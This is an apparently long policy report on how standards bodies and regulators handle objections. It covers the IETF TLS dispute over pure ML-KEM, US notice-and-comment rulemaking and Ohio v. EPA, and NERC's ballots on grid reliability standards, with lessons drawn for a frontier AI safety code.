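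Browsers have introduced ML-KEM in a hybrid with the elliptic-curve method X25519, so an attacker has to break both to read the traffic. Deirdre Connolly of the company SandboxAQ proposed a simpler approach in a draft, *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (2025), which defined three sizes of ML-KEM for use without an elliptic curve. The draft was a candidate for an informational RFC, and the public registry of TLS options would mark the new options "N" in its "Recommended" column. The hybrid was on the way to becoming a standard, marked "Y".

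Daniel J. Bernstein, the cryptographer who designed X25519, led the opposition. *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus* (Bernstein, 2026), an appeal, pointed to the poor record of new post-quantum algorithms. Researchers have broken 48% of the 69 that entered NIST's competition in 2017. One of these, SIKE, had protected tens of millions of real connections in an experiment before an attack broke its keys in 11 seconds. Elliptic curves still protected those connections, because the operators had used SIKE only as an extra layer. Bernstein also alleged that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was buying the IETF's endorsement of weakened cryptography, and cited the agency's history of sabotaging standards.

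Other opponents made narrower points. Nadim Kobeissi, also a cryptographer, objected that TLS 1.3 was deliberately designed to keep a session secure when one component fails, and that the draft gave up this property. Tanja Lange warned that readers would take any RFC as an endorsement, regardless of the letter the registry showed. Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, put the hybrid's overhead at 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing time.

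Supporters answered that some buyers, especially governments, must follow rules that prescribe ML-KEM alone, and that one algorithm is simpler to implement than two. Once quantum computers can break elliptic curves, the elliptic-curve part of the hybrid will add little. The mobile and wireless standards bodies 3GPP, O-RAN and IEEE 802.11 wanted a stable document to refer to. Huitema (2026) added in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* that the IETF already recommended the hybrid and was not proposing to discard it.

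The disagreement was therefore about whether the IETF should describe an option that it did not recommend. Nobody claimed that ML-KEM was broken.

### The adoption call and the appeals

The TLS chairs asked the group on 1 April 2025 whether to adopt the draft. Connolly, who is also a chair, stood aside. On 15 April Sean Turner, one of the other two chairs, announced consensus to adopt, and Bernstein complained the same day. He objected to the result and to the chairs giving no basis for it.

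| Bernstein filed with | Date | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| TLS chairs | 15 April 2025 | Stood by their decision, 25 April |
| Security area directors | 5 June 2025 | Paul Wouters declined to process it, 12 June |
| IESG | 12 August 2025 | Denied, without a ruling on consensus, 1 October |
| Security area directors | 6 October 2025, revised 13 October | Wouters declined both versions |
| IESG | 15 October 2025 | Told Wouters to rule on consensus, 31 October |
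| IESG | 23 December 2025, resent 16 January 2026 | Declined to overturn the decision to adopt |
| IAB | 24 April 2026 | Denied, 30 June 2026 |

Wouters, the area director responsible for the TLS group, gave two reasons for turning down the June complaint. Bernstein's email account could ask senders to agree to a possible payment of $250 before it accepted a message, and his complaint included a paragraph refusing to let the IETF publish modified versions of it. All IETF contributors must grant that right.

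The IESG's ruling of 1 October, *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), rejected the argument about the email account but upheld the one about the copyright paragraph. It accepted that Wouters could have disregarded the paragraph, but held that he was also entitled to stop and ask Bernstein what it meant. It also ruled that area directors may discuss an appeal in private if they publish their decision and reasons. The IESG left the question of consensus undecided because it considered that Bernstein had not made a valid complaint at the previous level, and it gave him 14 days to file again.

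On the same day, the IESG issued its *Statement on the Conflict Resolution and Appeals Processes* (2025), which set new requirements for the form of an appeal. Bernstein removed the copyright paragraph and filed again on 6 October. By his account, Wouters refused the complaint the next day because it did not meet the new requirements, which Bernstein had not seen. Wouters refused the revised version too.

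At the end of October the IESG (2025) stopped arguing about the form and asked Wouters to answer the question it had identified in the appeals, whether the chairs had been right to find rough consensus. He answered within hours, on 1 November. Of the 30 participants he counted, 23 favoured adoption, six opposed it, and one would have preferred not to adopt but could live with it. He also responded to the main objections, writing that ML-KEM had no known basic flaw, that it had come out of an open international competition, and that publishing an RFC would let the group attach its own warnings.

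This was the first ruling on the merits. It came 200 days after Turner's announcement and took less than a day to write. Both sides had contributed to the delay, because Bernstein could have deleted one paragraph in June and Wouters could have disregarded the paragraph.

Wouters was also an odd choice of judge because he had told Bernstein in April that he disagreed with him. The IESG had defended that early reply as an attempt to save time. It could have asked another area director. In the clause 12 example, three people who had taken no part in the drafting heard the appeal. Wouters's reasons were at least public, which let Bernstein reply to them point by point.

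Bernstein's last appeal went to the IAB, which upheld the outcome. The IAB did note that Wouters's first description of the adoption call "did not accurately describe the record" and that he had later given a more precise account. Opponents seized on that remark during the group's last call on the draft, and the IAB had to issue a clarification, which *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (Wouters, 2026) quotes in full. The IAB said it had found neither bad faith nor a lack of consensus, and had not found that the chairs exceeded the discretion RFC 2418 gives them.

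The IAB treated the case as a question about the chairs' discretion, although RFC 2026 also lets it rule on technical merit. Objectors have no right to make the IAB apply RFC 7282's stricter test. Bernstein also complained about private discussions, the handling of appeals by a single area director, and restrictions on his posts. The IAB also considered the IESG's duty to resolve disputes and found that the IESG had acted within the discretion RFC 2026 gives it.

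### Three last calls

The appeals did not stop the draft, and the chairs opened a last call on 5 November 2025, four days after Wouters's ruling. In December they announced that "we do not have consensus to publish the document as is", according to the IETF's *WG Last Call*. Bernstein had lost every appeal so far, but the chairs still took the objections to publication seriously.

A second last call did not settle the matter, and the chairs held a third from 24 June to 8 July 2026. *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Joseph Salowey, the other chair, declared rough consensus on 19 July. He wrote that more people had supported publication than opposed it, but that raw counts did not establish rough consensus. He and Turner put support among existing participants and people with demonstrated expertise at "roughly 7/10".

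Within hours Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's team on post-quantum cryptography, asked for the numbers and how responses had been weighed. Salowey answered that the emails were public, that rough consensus had no threshold, and that the chairs "do not intend to release any further detailed analysis". Da Pieve works for the same directorate-general as the AI Office, which had kept the comments on its Code confidential.

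Some objectors got results. Muhammad Usama Sardar, who had asked for a formal analysis of the design, wrote that the eighth draft had resolved his technical objections. Jacob Appelbaum pointed out that ML-KEM can expose the output of a computer's random-number generator to the other side of the connection, and the chairs added a warning about this to the ninth draft. They also added the official definition of "N", which means the IETF makes no statement on whether an option is suitable. Lange wrote that none of her concerns had been addressed.

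The chairs asked the IESG to publish the draft on 28 July. The IESG's *Last Call* (2026) invited comments from the whole IETF until 13 August, after which the IESG alone had to decide whether to publish. According to Ivezic, nobody had appealed the July finding of consensus as of 1 August. The hybrid had an easier path, and *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski and Stebila, 2026) became a standards-track RFC in August.

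*The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026), by the security consultancy Latacora, has since reported a statement by US agencies that AI labs have found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, and said this probably means better attacks on common elliptic curves. An Anthropic paper described a faster quantum attack on lattice problems, but only on problems much larger than those ML-KEM uses. Weaker elliptic curves would reduce the protection that the elliptic-curve part adds to the hybrid. But attacks on both kinds of mathematics are improving, which strengthens the case for not relying on either alone, and Latacora still recommends the hybrid.

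### The archive, the delay and the chairs

The public archive let outsiders check how comments were handled, which was impossible in the EU and ISO cases. Bernstein could compare the chairs' claim with the messages they had received, and the IAB could check an area director's summary against the record and correct it. Anyone can see that Farrel suggested RFC 7282's explanation of the golfing term "in the rough", because his wording is in the comments and, almost unchanged, in the published text.

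The archive does not record how the chairs weighed the messages. A reader can count the people for and against, but cannot tell whom the chairs counted as experts or which reply they thought answered Lange's objection. The list was also not fully open to Bernstein, the main objector. In October 2025, while he was pursuing his appeal, the chairs put his posts under moderation for 30 days, citing disruptive behaviour.

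The appeals over adoption took 441 days, from Turner's announcement to the IAB's ruling. They probably delayed the draft very little, because the group kept revising it, and the failed last calls delayed it more. The burden of the long process fell on the appellant and the volunteers who had to answer him. Its length also weakened the remedy, because by the time the IAB ruled, the group was in its third last call, and annulling the adoption would have undone more than a year of work. Web users lost little protection, since the hybrid was already spreading. According to Latacora, Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, reports that 73% of human traffic to its network now uses post-quantum encryption.

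The chairs had reason to look beyond the raw count in July. Opponents had been urging readers of other mailing lists to write in before "the vote" closed, which is close to Resnick's second case. But in that case, the chair asks the newcomers for arguments and ignores them only if they have none. Sorting people by past participation and expertise is quicker, but it could exclude a newcomer with a good argument. Reporting support as a fraction also raises the question that Farrel asked in 2013. Ivezic, a consultant on quantum security, thought the decision to publish was defensible and objected only to the unexplained count.

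RFC 7282 is also easier to apply to congestion than to this dispute. A group can settle whether a protocol has a way to back off. Whether to keep a second key exchange alongside ML-KEM, in case ML-KEM fails, is a judgement about how much protection to have against an unknown risk. More discussion may not change anyone's mind, and the chair has to decide when the group has answered the objections well enough. Turner and Farrell had both voted for Resnick's document in 2013, but in 2025 Turner declared consensus while Farrell was one of the six against adoption. Many objections to a frontier AI safety code will also concern judgements of this kind.

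Salowey was right that no threshold defines rough consensus, so a short list of the main objections, with the group's answer to each, would have explained his decision better than any breakdown of the numbers.

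## US notice-and-comment rulemaking: the duty to answer significant comments, and Ohio v. EPA

When the chairs of the IETF's TLS group declared rough consensus in July 2026, they declined to publish any detailed analysis of how they had weighed the responses. A US federal agency issuing a binding rule could not safely do the same. If it leaves an important objection unanswered, people and companies harmed by the rule can sue, and a judge can suspend or cancel the rule for that reason alone. In 2024 the Supreme Court suspended a smog plan covering much of the country over an objection that appeared most clearly in one sentence of the comments.

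### From proposal to final rule

Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the usual steps. An agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and opens a docket, a public file containing the proposal, the evidence behind it and the comments. Most dockets are on Regulations.gov, where anyone can submit a comment in a few minutes and read what others have filed. Commenters do not vote on the rule. The Act sets no minimum comment period, but agencies commonly allow 30 to 60 days.

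The agency's staff then decide what to change and publish a final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. If the final text differs so much from the proposal that the public could not have anticipated it, a court can require another round of comments. Agencies write most rules themselves, but an industry body writes the standards for the power grid and a federal commission approves them.

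The *Administrative Procedure Act*, in the National Archives' text, requires an agency to consider the relevant material it receives and publish "a concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. Congress did not require agencies to reply to comments, but judges later added that duty.

### How judges created the duty

In *Automotive Parts & Accessories Association v. Boyd* (1968), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to agency rules, warned agencies not to take the words "concise" and "general" too literally. The court said judges had to be able to see which major issues had come up and why the agency had settled them as it did.

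Courts turned that warning into a duty in two 1977 cases. In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products*, an appeals court in New York refused to enforce a Food and Drug Administration rule against a whitefish processor. The rule required processors to heat smoked fish to a set temperature to prevent botulism, and the agency had not answered commenters' objection that this would make smoked whitefish unsaleable. In *Home Box Office v. FCC*, a dispute over films and sport on pay television, the D.C. Circuit held that a chance to comment means little unless the agency responds to the significant points raised.

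*Home Box Office* also limited the duty to significant comments, meaning those that, if true, would give the agency a reason to change the rule. An agency can ignore a comment that is purely speculative and gives no basis for its claims, such as a message that merely calls AI dangerous. The microbiologist's comment would qualify as significant because it identified a gap in clause 12 and explained how a model could pass through it.

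In 1978 the Supreme Court told lower courts to stop imposing procedures that the Act does not contain. The duty to answer comments survived because judges could tie it to another part of the Act, which requires them to set aside "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions. In 1983, in *State Farm*, a case about the repeal of a car safety rule, the Court held that an agency acts arbitrarily if it ignores an important aspect of a problem. In 2015, in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*, it said explicitly that agencies must respond to significant comments.

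If a court finds that an agency did not answer a significant comment, it does not supply the answer itself, because it considers only the reasons the agency gave when it adopted the rule. The court can cancel the rule, suspend it while the case continues, or send it back for a better explanation and leave it in force meanwhile. The agency may later adopt the same rule with the missing answer added, but this can take years. In the clause 12 example, the panel also checked only whether the drafters had answered, but it gave them fourteen days to reply and left the rest of the code in force.

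### California's stricter rule

California's Government Code requires state agencies to summarise every objection and recommendation directed at a proposed rule, and to explain how they changed the text in response or why they did not. They can group repetitive or irrelevant comments. California agencies must therefore answer even weak objections, which a federal agency may leave unanswered if it judges them insignificant.

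California also checks the replies before a rule can take effect. A separate body, the Office of Administrative Law, reviews the whole file and can send it back if a comment has no response. Enforcing the federal duty depends on somebody having the money and the motive to sue after the rule is final. A California agency must also finish within a year of its notice or start again, which limits how long it can spend on its answers.

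ISO and IEC committees must respond to every comment too, but they can get away with "not accepted". California's law requires the reason.

### The smog plan and the states that dropped out

The Clean Air Act works much like co-regulation with a backstop. Each state writes its own plan for meeting federal air standards, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must impose a federal plan if a state's plan is inadequate. Because wind carries smog across borders, a state's plan must also stop its power plants and factories from contributing significantly to bad air in downwind states.

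In 2015 EPA tightened the limit on ozone, the main ingredient of smog, from 75 to 70 parts per billion. It later decided that many states' plans did too little to limit the pollution reaching neighbouring states. In April 2022 it proposed a single federal plan to replace them. The final version, published in June 2023, covered 23 states.

EPA listed the ways to cut emissions of nitrogen oxides, which form ozone, and the cost of each per ton removed. It then looked for the "knee in the curve", the point beyond which spending more would bring little extra benefit. Every power plant or factory of a given type had to make the cuts that cost less than that amount. The ceiling for power plants was $1,800 a ton in the early years and $11,000 later, and the ceiling for other industries was $7,500.

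Several states argued in their comments that EPA had rejected their plans unlawfully, and EPA cannot include a state in the federal plan unless it has validly rejected that state's own plan. The Air Stewardship Coalition, an industry group, wrote that if EPA treated the state plans differently, it would need "a new assessment and modeling of contribution" and another round of comments on the findings.

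Courts had already suspended EPA's rejections for four states when the final rule came out. In case more states dropped out, EPA added a severability clause, which would keep the plan in force unchanged in the remaining states. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, twelve of the 23 states had dropped out, and they accounted for over 70% of the emissions the plan was meant to address. Ohio, other remaining states and industry groups asked the Court to suspend the plan for them as well.

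### Five justices against four

The Supreme Court suspended EPA's plan on 27 June 2024 in *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency*. It considered whether EPA had explained its reasoning, and did not decide whether the limits were wrong. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that EPA had justified its cost ceilings by what 23 states could achieve together, so it had to explain why the same ceilings still made sense for fewer states. The severability clause showed that EPA had noticed the problem, but "awareness is not itself an explanation". At the hearing, the government's lawyer could not say with certainty that the numbers would be the same.

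Gorsuch added that EPA did not have to analyse every possible combination of states, only to explain why the plan would still be cost-effective with some of them missing. EPA had published such an explanation in April 2024, when it refused requests to reconsider the plan, but the Court would not consider reasons EPA gave after issuing the rule.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote the dissent for four justices. She read the coalition's comments as objecting that EPA had proposed a federal plan before it finished rejecting the state plans, an objection EPA had answered. The sentence about new modelling did not mention states leaving a finished plan or cost ceilings moving. EPA had received hundreds of comments and written nearly 1,100 pages of responses, and Barrett did not think one unexplained sentence in those comments had given it fair notice of these issues. The Clean Air Act also lets a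 court cancel a rule for a procedural error only if the rule would probably have been significantly different without the error, and she saw no sign of that.

The justices' deeper disagreement was about how EPA had found the knee in the curve, the point at which further spending on pollution controls stops being worthwhile. If EPA set its cost ceiling at what a typical American power plant spends to run its controls properly, which it put at about $1,600 a ton, the ceiling would be the same whether or not Texas was in the plan. But if EPA set the ceiling by adding up the improvements in air quality downwind, the knee could move once the plan no longer covered most of the emissions. Barrett showed that the ceilings came mainly from nationwide data and that EPA had checked the effect downwind only afterwards. Some commenters had criticised EPA for using nationwide data, and EPA had defended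 the choice in the final rule. Gorsuch found passages that suggested otherwise, but left the question open because the government had not argued the point.

Barrett has the better technical argument. But if she is right, EPA could have answered the objection in a paragraph, and the 1,100 pages it published did not include one. The case also shows that the judges who review an agency's answers can make technical mistakes. As first released, the majority opinion repeatedly called the pollutant nitrous oxide instead of nitrogen oxides, and the Court had to correct it.

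Lawyers drew different lessons from the case. The law firm Sidley, in *U.S. Supreme Court Stays EPA Ozone Interstate Transport Rule*, told clients that it showed the value of attacking an agency's factual assumptions in comments, since one inadequate answer can defeat a whole rule. Fortin, in *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency*, objected that the Court had faulted EPA over "a single oblique reference" and had substituted its own judgement for the agency's on a technical matter. *Ohio v. EPA and the Future of APA Arbitrariness Review*, a post on Notice & Comment, a Yale law journal's blog, also found the dissent more convincing.

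After Ohio, an agency has to worry about objections that nobody spelled out. Barrett pointed out that the challengers first cited the coalition's sentence in a reply brief. A company that wants to defeat a rule therefore has some reason to make a point obscurely in its comments and argue it fully only in court. That works against the purpose of a comment period, which is to raise problems while the drafters can still fix them.

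### An answer that came too late

The D.C. Circuit returned the record to EPA on 12 September 2024. Less than three months later, in December, EPA (2024) supplied the missing explanation of why the plan defined each state's duties independently of the others and could work in any combination of states. By then the plan was not in force in any state, because EPA had suspended it in the remaining eleven on 29 October to comply with the Supreme Court's order.

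After the presidency changed hands, EPA told the court that it meant to replace the plan and aimed to finish any new rule by fall 2026, according to a judge's statement in the D.C. Circuit (2025) case. The court put the lawsuits on hold in April 2025, according to the Chesapeake Bay Foundation, which had joined them to defend the plan. The court therefore did not decide whether the December explanation was good enough. In January 2026 EPA proposed the first phase of a rollback, which would treat eight states as having met their obligations to their neighbours, according to Harvard EELP's *Air Transport Rules*.

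The hold came ten months after the Supreme Court's order, with an election in between. The legal remedy for failing to answer a significant comment is to answer it, but a rule with powerful opponents may not last long enough for the agency to do so.

### Does the duty slow rulemaking to a halt?

Thomas McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, made the best-known case that rulemaking had "ossified", or become so slow and rigid that agencies avoided it, in his 1992 article *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*. In his account, companies hire lawyers and consultants to attack every detail of a proposal. Agencies can't tell which point a judge will focus on, so they defend everything, and their studies and preambles grow longer. White House reviews and analyses required by Congress add to the work. Agencies then propose fewer rules, leave outdated ones alone because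 changing them requires another rulemaking, and make policy through informal guidance. The Administrative Procedure Act makes guidance an easy alternative because it exempts "general statements of policy" from notice and comment (Justia, *2023 U.S. Code*, 2023).

Jason Webb Yackee, a law professor, and Susan Webb Yackee, a political scientist, both at the University of Wisconsin, tested McGarity's claim with data. In a 2010 article they used the government's twice-yearly list of rules in preparation, going back to the 1980s, to see whether rules subject to more procedures took longer to finish. On the whole they did not, and under some conditions they were finished faster. In 2012 they examined the Interior Department's rules from 1950 to 1990, which include the decade in which judges created the duty to answer. They found mixed and fairly weak evidence that the department had issued fewer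 rules and taken longer over them, as McGarity's claim implies.

Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, replied that ossification was real and that the Yackees had studied the wrong rules. Most federal rules are minor, and nobody sues over them. McGarity's argument concerns the expensive, contested ones, and the Interior Department writes few of those. Pierce's objection is strong, and the data have a related gap, since a list of proposed rules leaves out any that an agency was deterred from proposing.

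Evidence on major rules fits McGarity's view better. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that the workplace safety agency, OSHA, had taken more than seven years on average to issue a significant standard, and nineteen years in one case. Officials and experts blamed procedural requirements, changing priorities and the unusually demanding standard of review that courts apply to OSHA's rules. But the average covers the whole process, and much of that time passes before the public sees a proposal. The political scientist Rachel Potter argues in *Bending the Rules* (2019) that agencies also choose their pace, and delay a rule when the president, Congress or the courts seem hostile.

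Answering comments seems to account for a modest part of the delay. EPA published its final smog plan fourteen months after proposing it, and in that time it received hundreds of comments and wrote 1,100 pages of replies. A frontier AI code would resemble the smog plan more than a routine Interior rule, because it would be costly, technical and likely to be contested. Its drafters should expect to spend the most time gathering evidence that can withstand a challenge, which they would have to do even if they answered no comments.

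### Twenty-two million comments

In May 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which had barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. The proposal drew about 22 million comments, the largest docket in US history. The FCC adopted the repeal in December, after seven months, less time than the smog plan took.

The New York attorney general reported in 2021 that most of those comments, nearly 18 million, used false identities or the names of people who had not agreed. Broadband companies paid for a campaign that produced 8.5 million comments for the repeal, and one college student used software to file 7.7 million against it under invented names.

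The flood of comments barely slowed the FCC, because an agency responds to arguments, not to the number of people making them. A million copies of one message need one reply, or none if the message only expresses a preference. Resnick made much the same point about the hundred colleagues who wrote in to support an elegant algorithm.

When the case reached the D.C. Circuit in 2019, as *Mozilla v. FCC*, a few specific comments mattered more than the millions of others. Santa Clara County in California had warned that emergency services rely on ordinary internet connections, and firefighters there had their data slowed while fighting a wildfire. The court upheld most of the repeal but ruled that the FCC had not properly considered public safety or two smaller issues. It left the repeal in force and sent those issues back to the FCC, which answered them the following year. This remedy was much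 more proportionate than the one in the smog case, but it is possible only if the rest of a rule can stand while the agency fills the gap.

### Comments by machine, sorted by machine

Identical comments are easy to group, but AI can word every comment differently. Max Weiss, a Harvard student, tested this in 2019 with a language model far weaker than today's. He sent 1,001 generated comments to a federal consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme, where they made up more than half of the total, and later told the agency which they were. People he asked to tell the generated comments from human ones did no better than chance.

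By 2025 campaigners were using such tools in practice. The Los Angeles Times reported that opponents of rules to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters in southern California sent the regional air quality agency more than 20,000 messages through CiviClick, a campaign platform that uses AI. Some of the people the agency then contacted knew nothing of the messages sent in their names. The agency's board rejected the rules seven to five. It is impossible to say whether the messages decided the vote, but board members may be more sensitive to the number of messages than a court would be.

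Generated arguments are a harder problem than generated signatures. A language model can write fifty technical objections to clause 12, each with its own scenario, and a few could be good. The legal test is whether the point is significant, regardless of who or what wrote it. In 2021, the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, recommended that agencies use software to find duplicates and noted that a computer-generated comment can still contain useful information.

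Agencies also use AI to sort comments. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services has a system that groups public comments by topic and identifies duplicates, according to its department's inventory of AI uses. In July 2025 the Washington Post described a government tool meant to do most of the work of repealing federal rules, and in January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department planned to draft new rules with Google's Gemini.

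Sorting comments by software makes sense when tired staff would otherwise skim thousands of pages. But while flagging a worthless comment wastes ten minutes of someone's time, filing the one important sentence under "general opposition" can lose the agency the rule. The important sentence in the smog docket was the kind that a summary leaves out. An agency can reduce the risk of missing such a sentence by using software to group and rank comments and still having a person read everything that isn't a duplicate.

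### Rules that take effect before the comments

An agency can skip the comment period if it finds "good cause", meaning that taking comments first would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It must state its reasons in the rule. It often issues an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and invites comments afterwards. EPA issued three of these to carry out the court orders against the smog plan, because there was nothing to debate about following them.

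Agencies use the exception often. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35% of major rules over eight years without first publishing a proposal. In its sample, agencies asked for comments afterwards on 77 such rules but never responded to them on 26. The European standards bodies made a similar promise in October 2025, to publish first and deal with comments in the next version. The American record suggests that such promises are easily neglected once a rule is in force.

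Agencies can skip public comment for good cause, but courts read this exception narrowly. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit struck down an interim rule that let a truck engine maker pay a penalty and keep selling engines that broke a pollution limit, because rescuing one company was not an emergency. But in 2022 the Supreme Court accepted good cause for a rule, issued ahead of winter, that required health workers to be vaccinated against Covid-19. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to use the exception to repeal rules they considered unlawful.

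An interim rule suits sudden and serious dangers, and some frontier AI risks plausibly fit that description. The rule needs an expiry date or a fixed date for answering comments, but section 553 requires neither.

### Frontier AI: one proposal and no answers

A federal agency has once asked for public comment on duties for developers of the most advanced models. On 11 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, published *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have had to report every quarter if they planned, within six months, to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or to acquire a very large computing cluster, according to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The training threshold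 is ten times the EU's. Companies with nothing to report would have had to confirm that, according to a summary in the AI law database AGORA, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

The public had 30 days to comment on the reporting requirements proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asked for a voluntary channel through which company staff and outsiders could also report. Both points were legally significant because either could have changed the rule's text.

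Neither got an answer. The proposal rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, and by February 2026 the bureau had issued no final rule. An agency has to answer comments only when it issues a final rule, so one that lets a proposal lapse does not have to weigh or answer them. The comments are still on record for anyone who drafts a similar duty.

The bureau took another route for export controls, where Congress allows it to issue final rules without prior notice and comment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights (the trained parameters) of the most capable closed models. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* advised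 companies to start planning because the firm expected enough of the rule to survive the change of government. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which it never enforced. In March 2026 the department also withdrew a draft rule for a new worldwide chip permit system, after interagency review had ended but before any call for public comments, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

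The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed the old rule on 19 November 2026. This interim final rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It took effect on publication (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), and comments are open for 60 days. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, so the bureau will have about a month after comments close to correct a mistake before that deadline.

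The rule handles trade secrets sensibly. A company can mark parts of its comment confidential, but it must explain the legal grounds and file a second version for the public docket. The EU's AI Office kept all survey responses on its Code confidential, but it could have published most of them this way.

The federal government's main policy on frontier models has had no docket. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they share it with trusted partners, and forbids officials to turn this into compulsory licensing (Fenwick, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*). A classified testing process determines which models the order covers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the government reportedly finished the detailed framework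 in early August without publishing it, and considers the framework voluntary in name only. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was still unpublished in mid-October.

McGarity predicted that slow procedures would push agencies toward informal instruments like this one, but that is probably not the reason here. The vice president has openly preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, most recently in September, when the White House presented another order and an industry accord (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Developers who negotiate with officials can object in private, but outsiders such as the microbiologist cannot object to a text they have not seen.

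New York may become the first state to hold a formal comment process on frontier safety. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register by then with a new office in the Department of Financial Services (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The office got its first full-time employee only in September, when Governor Kathy Hochul also raised the possibility of requiring further safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026).

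A New York state agency that adopts a rule must publish an assessment of the comments, with its reasons for rejecting significant alternatives. For its recently proposed rule on "buy now, pay later" loans, the state's Department of Financial Services asked for information in July 2025, released an early draft for comment in February 2026 and published the formal proposal that July, according to Cooley's *NYDFS Proposes Rules to Enact Buy Now, Pay Later Statute*. If the AI office began in January 2027 and moved at the same pace, it would publish a formal proposal in about January 2028.

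## US power grid standards: what happens when an industry ballot blocks a rule

A US agency can issue the rule it wants once it has answered its commenters. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate electricity system, has less freedom with rules on grid reliability. It can order a rule, but an industry body writes the text, and the companies that must follow the rule vote on it. In August 2024 those companies voted down a rule on solar, wind and battery plants for the third time, twelve weeks before FERC's deadline.

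### Who does what under section 215

US grid reliability rules were still voluntary when a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Two years later Congress added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, which lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certify one organisation to write and enforce mandatory standards. In 2006 FERC certified the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit that utilities had founded in the 1960s.

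NERC submits each standard to FERC, which can approve it or send it back. FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular problem, but it can't write one itself or edit NERC's wording. The law requires FERC to give due weight to NERC's technical judgement, except on how a standard affects competition.

Companies that own, operate or use the high-voltage grid must follow NERC's standards even if they are not members. Under NERC's *Rules of Procedure* (2022), anyone directly affected by the grid's reliability, member or not, can take part in developing the standards.

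Section 215 requires NERC to give notice, take comments and balance the interests involved, but it doesn't mention a ballot. NERC chose to ballot the industry, under rules that FERC approved. Those rules let the industry repeatedly vote down a standard that FERC had ordered, so in 2010 FERC told NERC to change them. NERC's board approved a first version that June, but NERC held it back at the request of senior FERC staff, according to NERC's *ROP Section 300 Alternatives A and B* (2010). FERC accepted the final version, section 321 of NERC's rules, in 2011. It gives the board special powers when a ballot blocks a standard that FERC has ordered.

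### From a request to a ballot

A standard begins with a written request, which anyone can submit. NERC's Standards Committee, which the industry elects, appoints a drafting team of engineers and other specialists, mostly from affected companies. The team posts a draft for 45 days of comment, and the ballot takes place in the last ten days.

The team then publishes its replies to the comments. NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2024) on the second draft of the solar and wind rule covers 63 sets of responses from about 138 people at 91 companies. It came out two weeks after comments closed, and in it the team asked anyone whose comment had been overlooked to say so immediately. The EU Code's chairs, by contrast, did not reply to comments individually.

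If the ballot fails, the team revises the draft and posts it again, with no limit on the number of attempts. Once a draft passes, NERC holds a short final ballot, the board of trustees votes on adoption, and the text goes to FERC. An objector who loses at NERC can comment again at FERC, which, like other federal agencies, has to answer significant comments. The objector can then go to a federal appeals court.

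### How NERC counts the votes

Voters register in one of ten industry segments, such as transmission owners, generators, large electricity users or state regulators. A draft passes only if at least three quarters of the people who signed up for that ballot respond and at least two thirds of the weighted segment vote is in favour.

NERC calculates the share of votes in favour within each segment, then adds the weighted shares together. A segment with ten or more votes has a weight of 1, and a smaller one has a weight of 0.1 per vote, so that two voters in one segment don't carry as much weight as two hundred in another. As at ISO and IEC, the calculation excludes abstentions and votes against that come without a comment.

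Suppose 111 people from five segments vote on a draft that would be expensive for generators:

| Segment | For | Against | Share for | Weight | Weighted vote for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generators | 10 | 50 | 16.7% | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| Transmission owners | 18 | 2 | 90% | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Local utilities | 18 | 2 | 90% | 1.0 | 0.90 |
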